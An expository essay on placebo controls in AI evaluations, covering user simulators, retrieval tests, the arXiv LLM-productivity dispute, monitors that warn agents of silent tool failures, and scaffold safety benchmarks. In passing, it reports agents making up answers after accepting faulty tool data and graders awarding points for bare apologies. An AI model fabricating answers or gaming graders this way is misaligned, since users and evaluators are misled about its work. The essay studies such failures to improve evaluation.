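In *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) built their placebo by rearranging the real material instead of writing filler. They had trained a language model to play the user in tests of companion chatbots. Simulated users tend to be too cooperative, so a chatbot can score well just by asking many questions. Their simulated user is meant to talk about painful subjects only when the chatbot has earned its trust.

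Each simulated person comes with a list of things they might reveal and a condition for revealing each one. In one example, a woman complains freely that her parents are pressing her to marry. She has to feel heard before she admits that she would like a partner, and safe before she talks about her last relationship. She needs deep trust before she reveals her fear that nobody will ever want her, and even then she may never reveal it.

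The team wanted to know whether the trained simulator still needed these conditions in its prompt. They compared three versions of the prompt on the same trained model:

- The intact version paired each item with its proper condition.
- The stripped version kept the items and a general policy on disclosure, but removed the conditions and their explanations.
- The placebo kept all the conditions and scrambled the items among them, within the same person.

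The placebo prompt has the same length, layout and vocabulary as the original and differs only in pairing disclosures with the wrong levels of trust. For example, the woman might need deep trust before complaining about her parents but mention her deepest fear in her opening message.

Other ways of breaking the link would have changed more. Blank conditions would leave visible gaps. Items borrowed from another person might contradict the rest of the profile, for example by giving a single woman a husband. New conditions drawn at random would change how many items required deep trust. Scrambling within a person avoids these problems, but the program should force every item to move. A random shuffle of four items leaves one in its original place on average, so the placebo would otherwise keep part of the treatment.

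To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues had each simulated person talk to a supportive chatbot and to one that touched on sore points. A person scored +1 for sharing more than surface facts only with the supportive chatbot, −1 for doing so only with the other, and 0 for doing the same with both. A simulator whose people always open up, or never do, therefore averages 0.

Removing the conditions changed the average by −0.022 across 321 people, with an interval from −0.093 to 0.053. The placebo scored no higher than the version without conditions. Liu and colleagues conclude that the simulator had learned during training when to open up and no longer needed the conditions in its prompt.

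The placebo tests whether the stripped prompt put the simulator at a disadvantage just by looking unfamiliar, since the simulator was accustomed to prompts that included conditions. If so, the placebo, which has the familiar layout, should have done better than the stripped version, but it didn't. This reasoning is sound as long as the wrong pairings do no harm of their own, which could have cancelled out the benefit of the familiar layout. Scrambled material can do harm, as when Yin's shuffled training answers left a model worse than its baseline.

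GPT-5.3, which had no such training, also serves roughly as a positive control. It lost about two-fifths of its selective disclosure when the team stripped its prompt, so the measure can detect the loss of the conditions in a model that relies on them.

The placebo covers only the prompt at test time. Liu and colleagues also trained simulators without the conditions and used them to rank 12 companion chatbots. Rankings shifted by up to three places, compared with one place when the team reran its reference simulator with a new random seed. They conclude that the conditions matter during training. But rerunning a trained simulator doesn't show how much the rankings would vary between two identical training runs, and the team didn't train a simulator on scrambled conditions. The shift could come from the missing information, the shorter training prompts or chance differences in training.

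### Building a placebo for a safety harness

The same approach works on a single sentence. Suppose the medicine chatbot's engineers want to test whether one rule matters, such as "Ask about other medicines before you suggest a dose." Deleting the rule also shortens the prompt, so they compare this with replacing it with an equally long sentence about the pharmacy's opening hours. If unsafe replies increase equally after both changes, the loss of the rule is the likely cause. If they increase only after deletion, the change in length or layout is the more likely cause.

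Before running anything, the engineers should compare the exact prompts that reach the model in each arm. Programs usually edit prompts by searching for a sentence and replacing it, and many leave the prompt unchanged, without warning, if a single character doesn't match. The two arms would then be identical, and the engineers would conclude that the rule has no effect.

The placebo also has to require similar work from the model. If a harness makes the model write three sentences about risks before answering, the placebo should make it write three sentences about something else. If only the length of the instructions matched, the placebo's replies would be shorter, which could affect their grades.

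Whether to scramble the real rules or write neutral ones depends on the claim. Scrambling suits a harness that matches specific guidance to specific prompts, as Enmo Safety does. A general rule such as "never recommend more than the maximum dose" works just as well wherever it appears, so it should be replaced with neutral text instead. Every arm should run in the same period, in random order, so that an update to the model or the grader halfway through affects them all equally.

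## Placebos that keep part of the treatment

A placebo can accidentally contain some of the ingredient it is supposed to leave out, or do harm that an inert text would not. These two faults bias the measured content effect in opposite directions.

Let N be the points that a truly inert placebo would add, and let C be the points that the active ingredient adds on top of those. Suppose the actual placebo keeps a share c of the ingredient's effect and also costs the model h points, perhaps by distracting it. Then

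placebo lift = N + cC − h

The harness's own lift is N + C, so the measured content effect is

(N + C) − (N + cC − h) = (1 − c)C + h

Contamination (c) makes the content effect look too small, and harm (h) makes it look too large. The medicine chatbot's measured content effect was 8 points. Suppose one of the placebo's punctuation rules required "0.5 mg" instead of ".5 mg", which prevents some real dosing errors. If that rule kept a quarter of the harness's effect, the true effect would be 8 / 0.75, about 10.7 points. If the placebo had instead lowered the model's score by 3 points, the true effect would be 5 points. The formula is an approximation because it assumes that the effects add up.

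Comparing a placebo with a baseline that has no added text can detect only severe harm. This comparison exposed the damage done by Yin's shuffled training answers, but a placebo that scores above the baseline may also have done some harm. An experimenter has to measure contamination, c, separately because it can't be determined from the scores.

### Reference text that leaked into the placebo

*The Copy Ceiling* (O'Hare, 2026) tests a system that searches a collection of 8,146 concepts and puts the matching entries in a model's prompt. On 510 questions, ten models named 26.5% of the expected concepts without this text and about 92% with it. But a program that returned the supplied text unchanged would have scored 96.4%, a figure O'Hare calls the copy ceiling. In 11,360 checks, one for each pairing of a model with an expected concept, the models named an expected concept that was missing from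 the text only three times. The gain therefore shows that the text contained the right names, but it is weak evidence that the answers were better.

To test quality, O'Hare gave 57 questions to one model, Qwen3.8-27B. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 5 against a reference answer, without knowing which arm it came from. Five arms received some text:

| Arm | Text in the prompt | Gain over no text | Key names present |
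|---|---|---|---|
| True | The entries found for the question | +0.81 | 86% |
| Shuffled | The same entries with their sentences in random order | +0.75 | 86% |
| Masked | The same entries with the matched concepts' titles replaced by labels such as "Entity-1" | +0.75 | 18% |
| Irrelevant | The entries found for a different question | +0.63 | 29% |
| Fluent noise | Random entries on other concepts, cut to the same length | +0.60 | 17% |

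All five arms beat no text after correction for multiple comparisons. The true text scored 0.15 points higher than the irrelevant text (95% interval −0.13 to 0.45) and 0.17 points higher than the fluent noise (−0.08 to 0.45). These differences vary slightly from those in the table because each comparison uses only the questions that both arms answered.

The last column is O'Hare's measure of leakage. Each question's key names were its stated topic and the titles of its matching entries. A name counted as present if the text contained the whole name or at least 80% of its longer words. O'Hare chose irrelevant texts whose matched concepts did not overlap with the question's, but general terms recur throughout the collection. Only 13 of the 56 irrelevant texts contained none of the key names.

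If the benefit of the text is proportional to the key names in it, the irrelevant text kept 0.29 / 0.86, or 34%, of that benefit. Dividing 0.15 by the remaining 66% gives a corrected content effect of about 0.23 points, and the same calculation for the fluent noise gives about 0.21. On this assumption, leaked names hid only a small part of the effect, and unrelated entries would still account for most of the 0.81-point gain. The uncertainty is large, though. The correction also raises the upper end of the first interval from 0.45 to about 0.68, and reliably detecting a difference of 0.15 would take about 400 questions.

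Counting names could also miss other kinds of contamination. Both unrelated texts came from the same collection as the true one, so they showed the model its vocabulary and its way of defining things. The reference answers came from that collection too, so an answer in the same style may have matched them better. The answers without text also came from an earlier study with a smaller output limit, which could have lowered the baseline. An equally long text on another subject, like Huang's guide to office supplies, would help separate these explanations.

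The average may also hide a difference between two groups of questions. On 24 questions about the collection's specialist subjects, the true text scored 0.61 points higher than each of the two unrelated texts, but on 33 questions about thinly covered subjects, it scored slightly lower than both. Neither result was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and O'Hare treats the split as a hypothesis for a larger study.

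### What a difference of zero can show

Scores with the true and masked texts differed by 0.00 points, with a 95% interval from −0.23 to 0.23. Masking removed only the titles of the matched concepts. It left the definitions, the relations between concepts and the other names, which often contained the answer. The result therefore doesn't show that the content of the text is irrelevant.

The masked text looks almost empty at 18% largely because most of the key names O'Hare counted were the titles that masking had removed. The question usually named its subject, so the model could probably work out what "Entity-1" referred to. If masking left almost all of the active ingredient, c is close to 1, and (1 − c)C will be close to zero however much the content helps.

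The result supports the narrower conclusion that hiding the titles changed this model's average score by less than about 0.25 points in either direction. O'Hare set an equivalence margin of 0.25 points for a different comparison in the paper. The masked result would fit within that margin, but O'Hare did not set one for this comparison and does not claim equivalence.

The shuffled text has a similar limitation. It scored within 0.02 points of the true text, but its sentences were intact, so it tested only whether their order mattered.

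### When some arms lose more answers

These results come from a rerun. In O'Hare's first attempt, the model's reasoning and answer shared a limit of 1,536 tokens, and the model returned nothing if the reasoning used them all. Out of 56 questions each, the irrelevant arm lost 28 answers (50.0%), the true arm 24 (42.9%), the masked arm 23 (41.1%) and the shuffled arm 20 (35.7%).

Unequal losses can create a difference between arms that are equally good. Suppose every arm would score 4 on each of 28 easy questions and 2 on each of 28 hard ones, for an average of 3, and that the model runs out of tokens only on hard questions. With 28 losses, the irrelevant arm would keep only easy questions and average 4.0. With 20 losses, the shuffled arm would also keep eight hard questions and average 3.56. The irrelevant text would appear 0.44 points better because it made the model fail more often.

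O'Hare avoided this error by comparing two arms only on questions that both had answered. But this paired comparison left 23 questions for the true and irrelevant texts, and the estimated difference was 0.39 points, more than twice the 0.15 in the rerun. Pairing also discards information about the excluded questions. If irrelevant text sometimes confuses the model so much that it reasons until it runs out of tokens, pairing removes the questions on which that text did the most harm.

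Another option is to score every missing answer as zero. This suits a decision about whether to deploy the system, because a missing answer doesn't help the user. It is less useful for estimating the effect of the content, because the result would depend on the token limit.

The best remedy is to prevent lost answers. In the rerun, O'Hare allowed 4,096 tokens, with one retry at 8,192 when an answer came back empty, and each arm lost only one to three answers. The pattern of results was the same on the 51 questions answered in every arm.

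### A placebo that keeps known information on purpose

An experimenter may also have a good reason to leave part of the treatment in the placebo. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) studied a small neural network learning modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, in this case a 97-hour one. Truong saved snapshots of the network during training and disturbed each one by tripling, for 200 steps, a setting that shrinks the network's weights. Truong measured each snapshot's reaction as the resulting change in its test error 500 steps after the disturbance began.

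The aim was to pair each snapshot with one from a separate training run that would react in the same way. One matching formula used three ordinary measurements: the overall size of the weights, the training error and the test error. A second formula added 15 measurements of the network's internal structure, which reduced the average gap between the reactions of paired snapshots by 16.06%.

The three ordinary measurements predicted most of the variation in the other 15. Truong therefore split each of the 15 into the part those three predicted and a remainder. The placebo kept the predicted part and swapped the remainders between training runs. Across 100 such placebos, the median gain was 0.1294, and 30% matched or beat the real measurements.

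Truong then ran a placebo panel to find out why the placebo gained anything at all. It compared three sets of 15 numbers, each with its own swapped placebos:

| Set | Predictable part | Remainder | Median gain of its placebos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real measurements | Kept | Real | 0.1101 |
| Synthetic | Kept | Random, with the same correlations | 0.1139 |
| Pure noise | Removed | Random | 0.0306 |

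The synthetic set's placebos gained as much as those of the real measurements, although the synthetic remainders never contained information about the network, so most of the gain must come from the predictable part. When Truong removed that part too, the gain fell to about 0.03, roughly what any 15 extra numbers would add. The other 0.08 came from repeating information the first formula already had. Truong suggests that this repetition helped the formula fit patterns it could not capture well from the three measurements alone.

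Whether this placebo is contaminated depends on the question. Truong asked whether the internal measurements add anything to the ordinary ones, so the predictable part belonged in the placebo. If Truong had asked whether internal measurements help to match snapshots at all, the same placebo would have contained much of the treatment.

The panel also shows how much these gains vary by chance. Before any swapping, the synthetic set gained 0.0505, while its placebos had a median gain of 0.1139. Its remainders were already random, so swapping them only replaced them with other random remainders. The difference of 0.06 between those gains is about twice the 0.031 by which the real measurements beat the median placebo in the main test. Truong argues that the real measurements contain structure the synthetic ones lack, because the real ones gained 0.1606 and the synthetic ones 0.0505, but a single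 synthetic set is weak evidence for this.

As a positive control, Truong added a known signal to the real measurements. The test detected it reliably at a strength of 0.710, but the matching signal in the real measurements was only 0.092. Truong concludes that a lack of sensitivity is unlikely to explain the negative result. This conclusion holds for a strong signal, but the test would probably miss one as weak as 0.092.

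### Did the placebo find the real adopters?

In the dispute over scientific productivity, the effect under study contaminated the placebo. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, estimated that authors on the preprint repository arXiv produced 36.2% more papers after adopting a language model. They dated each author's adoption to the first month in which a detector flagged one of that author's abstracts as machine-assisted.

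Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that this dating rule can create an increase on its own. If the detector flags each paper with probability p, the chance of at least one flag in a month with n papers is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Busy months are therefore more likely to produce the first flag. The baseline is the month before the first flag, which must contain no flagged papers and so tends to be quiet. Later months have no such restriction. If papers arrive at random around a constant average, later months will still exceed the baseline by p / (1 − p), which is 25% when p is 0.2. In simulations with no true effect, a standard test found a significant increase in 99.8% of cases.

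The critics then tried three placebos on real data. Their reconstruction of the original analysis gave an average rise of 0.36 on a logarithmic scale, or about 43%. Flagging abstracts that contained everyday words such as "data" gave 0.37, flagging papers at random gave 0.30, and running the detector on papers from before ChatGPT gave 0.11. Renault and colleagues argued that a rise of this kind is not distinctive evidence that language models have an effect, though they did not claim that the models have none. In the abstract of the version later published in PNAS, which the Paris-Saclay research centre RITM reproduces, they state more forcefully that the dating rule alone creates spurious evidence of gains.

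Kusumegi and colleagues accept that the artefact exists but argue that the placebos exaggerate it. If language models really do make authors more productive, the extra papers increase the chance that an author is flagged at random, often soon after the author's real adoption. The 1.3- to 1.5-fold excess of real adopters in the placebo groups remained among authors with similar output before ChatGPT, so prolific authors' greater chance of receiving both kinds of flag doesn't fully explain it. A placebo result that matches the detector's therefore doesn't rule out a real effect.

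The objection is sound, but contamination alone probably doesn't explain why the everyday words did as well as the detector. In the formula above, contamination shrinks a real content effect but eliminates it only if the placebo keeps the whole treatment. The tie more likely arose because the rules fired at different rates. Renault and colleagues found that random flags on 10%, 20% and 30% of papers gave rises of 0.16, 0.31 and 0.44. The everyday words gave rises of 0.31 to 0.40, equivalent to random flags on 20% to 27% of papers, while the original detector flagged 14.7%. The everyday words therefore had more of the incidental feature than the treatment did, as does a placebo prompt that is longer than the harness it imitates.

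In *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi and colleagues randomly flagged papers at the same rate as the detector. The rise measured with the detector exceeded the placebo's by 0.119 (95% interval 0.068 to 0.169), or about 13%. With a stricter detector that flagged 5.4% of papers, the excess was 0.183, or about 20%. The critics' figures also suggest an excess. Interpolating between their random flags gives a rise of about 0.23 at a rate of 14.7%, which is 0.13 below the 0.36 in their reconstruction. This comparison assumes that their rebuilt detector flagged papers at a similar rate.

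Kusumegi and colleagues also used designs that avoid the quiet baseline month. In one, they identified adopters from flags in 2023 and compared these adopters' output in the first half of 2024 with their output in the first half of 2022. It rose by 17.3%, or by 25.1% with the stricter detector. The same procedure gave changes of −0.9% and 0.0% on data from before ChatGPT, so the dating artefact is unlikely to explain the rise. But this design has no comparison group of non-adopters, so a general increase in publishing could account for some of the rise. In another design, they compared new adopters with authors who had not yet adopted or never did, and found a rise of about 7%. They consider this a lower bound because some of the comparison authors adopted later.

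All of these estimates are below the original 36.2%, although they measure slightly different things and some are deliberately conservative. Kusumegi and colleagues argue that the association is positive but make no claim about its exact size. They also do not claim that language models caused it, since an author starting a productive period may adopt one to cope with the extra writing.

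## Agent warnings delivered at the wrong moment

A placebo can also contain the treatment's full text and differ only in timing. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) uses such a placebo to test a monitor that looks for silent tool failures and warns an AI agent about them. An agent usually notices when a tool times out, but it may not notice when a tool returns a negative share price in the normal format.

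### How the monitor works

The monitor uses clean runs of other tasks to learn rules that each tool's results have always satisfied. For example, a price is positive, or the flight number in the result matches the one in the request. When a result breaks a rule, the monitor passes the result to the agent unchanged and attaches a warning. The warning names the broken rule and lists tools the agent could try next, including the suspect tool. The agent can ignore the warning.

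The main tests used ToolMaze, a benchmark built from 270 simulated tools in *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026). A task might require an agent to look up the weather, convert the temperature and send an alert. The benchmark corrupts one tool's output, either on the first call only or on every call. Panthi and Abdelfattah chose 80 tasks from the two hardest levels, where the agent can reach the goal by another route. Across four models, the monitor raised task completion from 10.9% to 28.1%, a gain of 17.2 points (95% interval 11.3 to 23.4).

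An obvious explanation is that the warning reaches the agent just as it is about to rely on a bad result. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) gives some reason to expect this, because agents in its tests made up answers after accepting faulty data when they first saw it, before any retry.

### The same warning on a later result

To test the timing of warnings, Panthi and Abdelfattah ran four arms on 57 new tasks with two models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Every warning came with a list of tools to try and had the same general wording: "This result may be unreliable; verify it before relying on it."

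In the correctly timed arm, the monitor attached the warning to the result that had broken a rule. In the placebo arm, it let that result through without comment and attached the warning to the next result that looked sound. In a fourth arm, it attached a warning to every result.

| Arm | V4 Flash, completed out of 57 | Gain over baseline | V4 Pro, completed out of 57 | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
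| Baseline, no warnings | 12 | | 14 | |
| Correct timing | 16 | +7.0 | 17 | +5.3 |
| Placebo, late warning | 17 | +8.8 | 15 | +1.8 |
| Warning on every result | 20 | +14.0 | 26 | +21.1 |

The preregistered comparison was correct timing minus placebo, with both models combined. The difference was 0.88 points, or one task out of 114, with a 95% interval from −4.39 to 6.14.

The interval makes it unlikely that a correctly timed warning raises the score by more than about 6 points compared with a slightly late one, or lowers it by more than about 4. Across both models, the correctly timed arm completed seven more tasks than the baseline, a gain of 6.1 points. The top of the interval is also 6.1 points, so the data are compatible with timing producing all of that gain or none of it.

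The lift is also uncertain. Neither the correctly timed arm nor the placebo was significantly better than the baseline on either model. When Panthi and Abdelfattah later reran the same 57 tasks, Flash's baseline rose from 12 completions to 17 with no change in treatment, an increase as large as the placebo's gain on Flash. The evidence that the monitor helps comes mainly from the larger experiment, which had no placebo.

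Panthi and Abdelfattah estimate that a comparison of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more. That is probably too pessimistic, because they took the estimate from another comparison with the same number of pairs. The timed and placebo arms disagreed on only 11 of 114 pairs, and at that rate of disagreement the study could have detected a difference of roughly 8 points.

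The placebo was also mild. The next sound result may come just one step after the faulty one, when the agent can still go back. The delay would matter more if the agent had already sent an email or made a payment. The placebo may also have let the agent identify the suspect result. Panthi and Abdelfattah describe the delayed warning as identical to the timely one, so its list probably still included the tool that had failed.

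### Could the scoring have produced the gain?

ToolMaze marks each run as a success or a failure. Zhu and colleagues don't state whether a program or a language model decides, but a program is more likely. They list every valid sequence of tool calls before testing, and their examples of failed runs describe agents that skipped a required tool or never finished a valid sequence. A program could check all of this from a log. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), who tested the monitor independently in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, write only that ToolMaze is "scored by its own judge".

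If a program does the scoring, the warnings can't have gained points by making the agent sound careful, as they might under a fallible rubric. Even a language model would have less room for subjective judgement here than when it rates quality. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, two model judges agreed closely when they compared answers with a known truth (kappa 0.91), but much less when they labelled the agent's behaviour (0.58).

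The monitor also helped on τ-bench, which simulates a shop's customer service and scores the final state of the shop's records. Completion rose by 14.0 points on Flash and 12.0 on Pro, both statistically significant. These gains are better evidence of a real improvement, because a reassuring tone doesn't change the records.

A scoring program can still pass runs that used corrupted values. In another ToolMaze experiment, Panthi and Abdelfattah could trace such values in 122 baseline runs. The values had spread into later tool calls or final answers in 27 of those runs, and 17 of the 27 passed. A warning that steers an agent towards the required tools could therefore raise the completion rate without making every answer correct.

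With that reservation, a gain in the placebo arm here probably reflects a real improvement, unlike the points that graders gave for bare headings or apologies. If late warnings help as much as timely ones, the agent still completes more tasks, and the placebo result casts doubt only on the explanation that the agent needs to hear about the fault at the right moment.

### The list of alternative tools

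Panthi and Abdelfattah's next experiment is evidence against the idea that any warning helps, whenever it arrives. They had noticed that the warnings on every result also gave the agent a list of alternative tools. On Pro, the arm with these warnings had 14 wins over the baseline, and in nine of them the agent's first move was to call a substitute from the list.

They reran the 57 tasks with no warnings, with the caution and the list on every result, and with only the caution on every result. Across both models, the agents completed the task in 29 of 114 runs without warnings, 30 with only the caution, and 43 with the caution and the list. Adding the list to the caution raised the completion rate by 11.4 percentage points (95% interval 2.6 to 20.2), while the caution alone raised it by 0.9 (−6.1 to 7.9).

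The bare caution may have added little because the agents had already received one. Every arm, including the baseline, used a standing prompt from ToolMaze that tells the agent tools may fail and to check their outputs. Zhu and colleagues had compared this prompt with one that doesn't mention failure, and found that the ToolMaze prompt raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate on silent faults at the two hardest levels from 9.5% to 17.0%. So a general caution may well help the first time but add little when repeated.

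Keeping the list in the timing placebo was right for testing the warning's timing, but it would heavily contaminate a test of the warning's content.

An earlier control instead varied how the warning described the fault. Both versions included the list. Agents completed 40 of 114 tasks when the warning named the broken rule and 43 when it gave only the general caution. The interval for the difference runs from −11.4 to 6.1 points, so naming the rule might still help somewhat.

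Panthi and Abdelfattah conclude from these ToolMaze controls that the list of tools produces the effect. That is the best reading of the data, but they never tested a correctly timed caution without the list. The bare caution appeared on every result, about 550 times per model, and an agent may learn to ignore a warning it sees that often. The correctly timed arm gave only 80 to 91 warnings per model, and a caution that rare might work without the list.

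The τ-bench results suggest that a warning can help without listing substitute tools. The warning used there included the function name, the broken rule, the expected and observed values, and an instruction to use the documented tools, but it didn't list any. When the fault was an impossible order status, Flash's completions still rose from 6 out of 50 to 20, and no task that had passed without the warning failed with it.

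Dip and colleagues asked seven models to count records in a database whose search filters silently failed. Without a warning, 74.0% of the answers were wrong, and a warning based on a reliable check lowered this only to 70.1%. When the prompt also allowed the agent to answer that the count could not be determined, the figure fell to 18.2%, but correct answers also became rarer because the agents mostly abstained. The same permission without the check had almost no effect. In these tests and in ToolMaze, a warning had the most effect when the agent also had an acceptable next step.

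### What a deployer and a researcher would conclude

A company mainly needs the monitor to beat its current system, so a tie with the late-warning placebo is no reason to reject the monitor. The tie does suggest that the company needn't spend much on timing each warning to the exact step, at least where mistakes are easy to reverse.

The company might not need the detector. The arm with warnings on every result completed 46 tasks, while the correctly timed arm completed 33. Panthi and Abdelfattah write that targeting warnings with the detector reduced the number of warnings without a detected loss of completions, but this gap of 13 tasks is as large as the one they attribute to the list. The detector never fired on nine of the 57 tasks, which may explain part of the gap. They didn't test the simpler option of listing each tool's substitutes once in its description.

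Other simple alternatives belong in the comparison too. When Dip and colleagues tested seven open models on ToolMaze's silent faults, agents with the monitor completed 30.5% of tasks, against 23.2% with a checklist. Agents that sent every tool call twice and used the second result, with no warning, completed 43.7%. Repeating calls works only when the fault clears by itself, and it can duplicate a booking or a payment.

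How often tools fail silently matters more to the company than the timing does. On 114 runs without faults, agents completed 74 with the monitor and 74 without it, with five successes unique to each arm. If a share π of tasks contains a fault, the point estimates give an overall gain of 17.2π points, or about 0.17 points when π is 1%. Taking the unfavourable end of both intervals, the gain is

11.25π − 5.26(1 − π)

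which is positive only when π is above about 32%.

For a researcher who wants to explain the gain, however, this experiment provides no evidence that timing matters, though an effect of a few points remains possible. Settling the question would require varying timing and content separately, with a punctual and a late warning, each with and without the list.

Two other studies vary the content of the message. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026), a study of messages between agents, does the reverse of the timing placebo by delivering a neutral message in the same format through the same channel. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) varies both content and timing. It sends a chatbot either its full character description or a short reminder, at fixed points or when a monitor detects drift. But the fixed schedule always gives three reminders, while the monitor can give zero to five, so a difference between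 them could come from the number of reminders. Panthi and Abdelfattah's placebo largely avoids this problem because it delivered 155 of the 159 warnings it had held back.

The new experiment would also need more tasks. If outcomes still differed between the arms in about a tenth of pairs, the timing comparison alone would need roughly 200 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point effect.

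## Control questions in a study of agent scaffolds and safety scores

Gringras (2026) used factual questions as negative controls in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a large study of whether scaffolds make models less safe. A scaffold is code that organises a model's work on a task, for example by splitting it into several calls to the model. Most scaffolds aren't meant to make the model safer. Gringras published the study in March 2026 and revised it in October, changing several figures and withdrawing some of his claims about the controls.

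### Four configurations and a two-point margin

Six models answered the same 2,617 questions in four configurations:

- **Direct.** The model gets the benchmark's instructions and the question in a single call.
- **ReAct.** The model alternates between reasoning and actions, and can use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad.
- **Critic.** A second copy of the model checks the first answer for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and the first copy may then revise it.
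- **Map-reduce.** The model splits the question into sub-questions, separate "worker" calls answer those, and a final call combines the results.

The questions came from BBQ (social bias), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), a set on sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinion), and a mix of XSTest and OR-Bench, whose mostly benign prompts test for over-refusal. They produced 62,808 answers. The revision analyses only 60,112 of them, mainly because a provider had sent 2,000 of Gemini 3 Pro's sycophancy questions to an older model.

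Gringras preregistered the main hypotheses. For the refusal questions, he removed traces of the scaffold before a language model graded the replies. The other three benchmarks are multiple choice, so a program picked out the chosen letter and there was no need to remove those traces.

He considered 2 points the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy, so he counted a scaffold as equivalent to direct use if the 90% interval for the difference lay entirely within 2 points of zero. ReAct and the critic each lowered the overall safety score by 0.8 points and met this standard. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra failure for every 14 questions.

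The overall scores hide a good deal. The table shows the change from direct use on each benchmark, in points.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

The critic looks harmless overall because a 7.6-point loss on bias questions roughly cancels its gains elsewhere. Only four of these 12 differences are equivalent to zero under the 2-point standard. The pooled equivalence result would not reassure someone deploying the critic in a hiring tool, where the loss on bias questions would matter.

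### Workers that never saw the options

A BBQ question might describe two people, ask which of them did something, and offer both names and "Not answerable" as options. Under map-reduce, the workers receive only their sub-questions. Gringras traced 1,285 calls and found that at most 4% of the workers' prompts contained the answer options. The final call received the options, but it had to choose a letter using answers from workers that had not received them.

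To test whether this caused the loss, he added the options to every worker's prompt, with an instruction to consider them. He ran this version on BBQ and TruthfulQA questions and calculated

recovery = (score with options restored − map-reduce score) / (direct score − map-reduce score)

The first version of the study gave these results, in percent:

| Model | Recovery | Map-reduce | Options restored | Direct |
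|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89 | 75.0 | 87.5 | 89.0 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 73 | 61.5 | 74.5 | 79.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64 | 45.9 | 65.5 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 67.7 | 73.5 | 82.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | none | 69.3 | 66.0 | 74.3 |

Gringras concluded that dropped options explained 40% to 89% of the map-reduce loss. In the revision, the range is 40% to 91% for the same four models, again with no recovery for Llama 4. He now accepts that these figures can't be used to divide up the 7.3-point loss, because it covers four benchmarks and the test covered only two.

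A comparison with the agent framework LangChain also supports the explanation. In LangChain's map-reduce chain, the workers see the whole original question. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek lost 4 points with that chain and 28 with Gringras's. The sample is small, and the chains may differ in other ways, but the gap is hard to attribute to splitting up the task.

The test still needs a placebo, because restoring the options also made each worker's prompt longer and told the worker to consider a list of possible answers. A placebo arm would add the options from a different question, with the same instruction. If DeepSeek recovered most of its loss in that arm too, the absence of the question's own options would not explain the loss.

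The recovered part of the loss is an artefact only in the sense that the score doesn't establish that the model became more biased. The system did choose worse answers to the questions it was given, and a company that passes multiple-choice decisions through such a pipeline would get them too. A smaller part of the loss is a scoring artefact in the strict sense. Under map-reduce, the program could not read 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice answers, compared with 0.3% under direct use, and it counted them as unsafe. Leaving out unreadable answers reduces Opus's loss from 14.7 points to 10.7, although the omitted questions may have been harder than the rest.

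### A neutral chain of calls

Gringras lists the lack of a placebo among the ways his study differs from a clinical trial, but one of his follow-up experiments has something close to one. Each model answered 300 BBQ and 300 TruthfulQA questions directly and through chains of four calls. One chain had neutral instructions. Another told the model to look hard for bias (on BBQ) or for misconceptions (on TruthfulQA). Averaged over the six models, the percentages of correct answers were:

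| Questions | Direct | Neutral chain | Chain with strong instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 92.6 | 91.9 | 82.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 85.7 | 85.8 | 93.1 |

The neutral chain changed almost nothing on average, so the instructions' content accounts for nearly all of the 9.8-point loss and the 7.4-point gain. The loss on BBQ came mostly from questions whose passage gives the answer. On those, models told to look for bias answered "unknown" 31.6% of the time, up from 9.4%. The critic in the main study had similar instructions, which probably explains much of its 7.6-point loss.

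However, the neutral chain's average on TruthfulQA again combines gains and losses that cancel out. Llama 4 gained 10.3 points, while GPT-5.2 lost 4.4 and Mistral lost 4.0. The extra calls alone changed these models' scores, so a comparison with direct use alone would have overstated the content effect for Llama 4 and understated it for GPT-5.2 and Mistral.

### The same questions with and without options

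If hiding the answer options changes scores, the usual multiple-choice scores may depend on the format. Gringras gave five models 220 questions, once with options and once as open questions. A program scored the letter choices, and Gemini 3 Flash graded the open answers.

| Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| BBQ, first version | 83.0% | 99.2% | +16.2 |
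| BBQ, revised | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| AI factual recall (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (control) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

MMLU tests general knowledge. The AI factual recall questions cover facts such as whether the model uses self-attention, a standard component of language models.

Models could plausibly behave better without options, since they can say that a passage doesn't name the culprit and aren't shown the flattering answer. But about 70% of the original BBQ gap has disappeared, because the multiple-choice score rose by 11.3 points between versions. The revised text doesn't explain the change. One possible cause is how the program picks out the answer. In the follow-up experiment, taking the last valid letter in a reply instead of an earlier one raised Llama 4's direct BBQ score from 76.7% to 93.0%. A control meant to catch a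 lenient open-ended grader would miss this kind of fault unless it also affected the control questions.

### The control that moved

Gringras originally chose TruthfulQA as a negative control for the scaffolds. He expected no change, but map-reduce cut the score by more than 19 points. In the first version of the paper, he used the format results to reinterpret this drop as an effect of the changed format rather than a loss of truthfulness. TruthfulQA's wrong options are common misconceptions, so a model that no longer sees the options has to recall the truth instead of recognising it.

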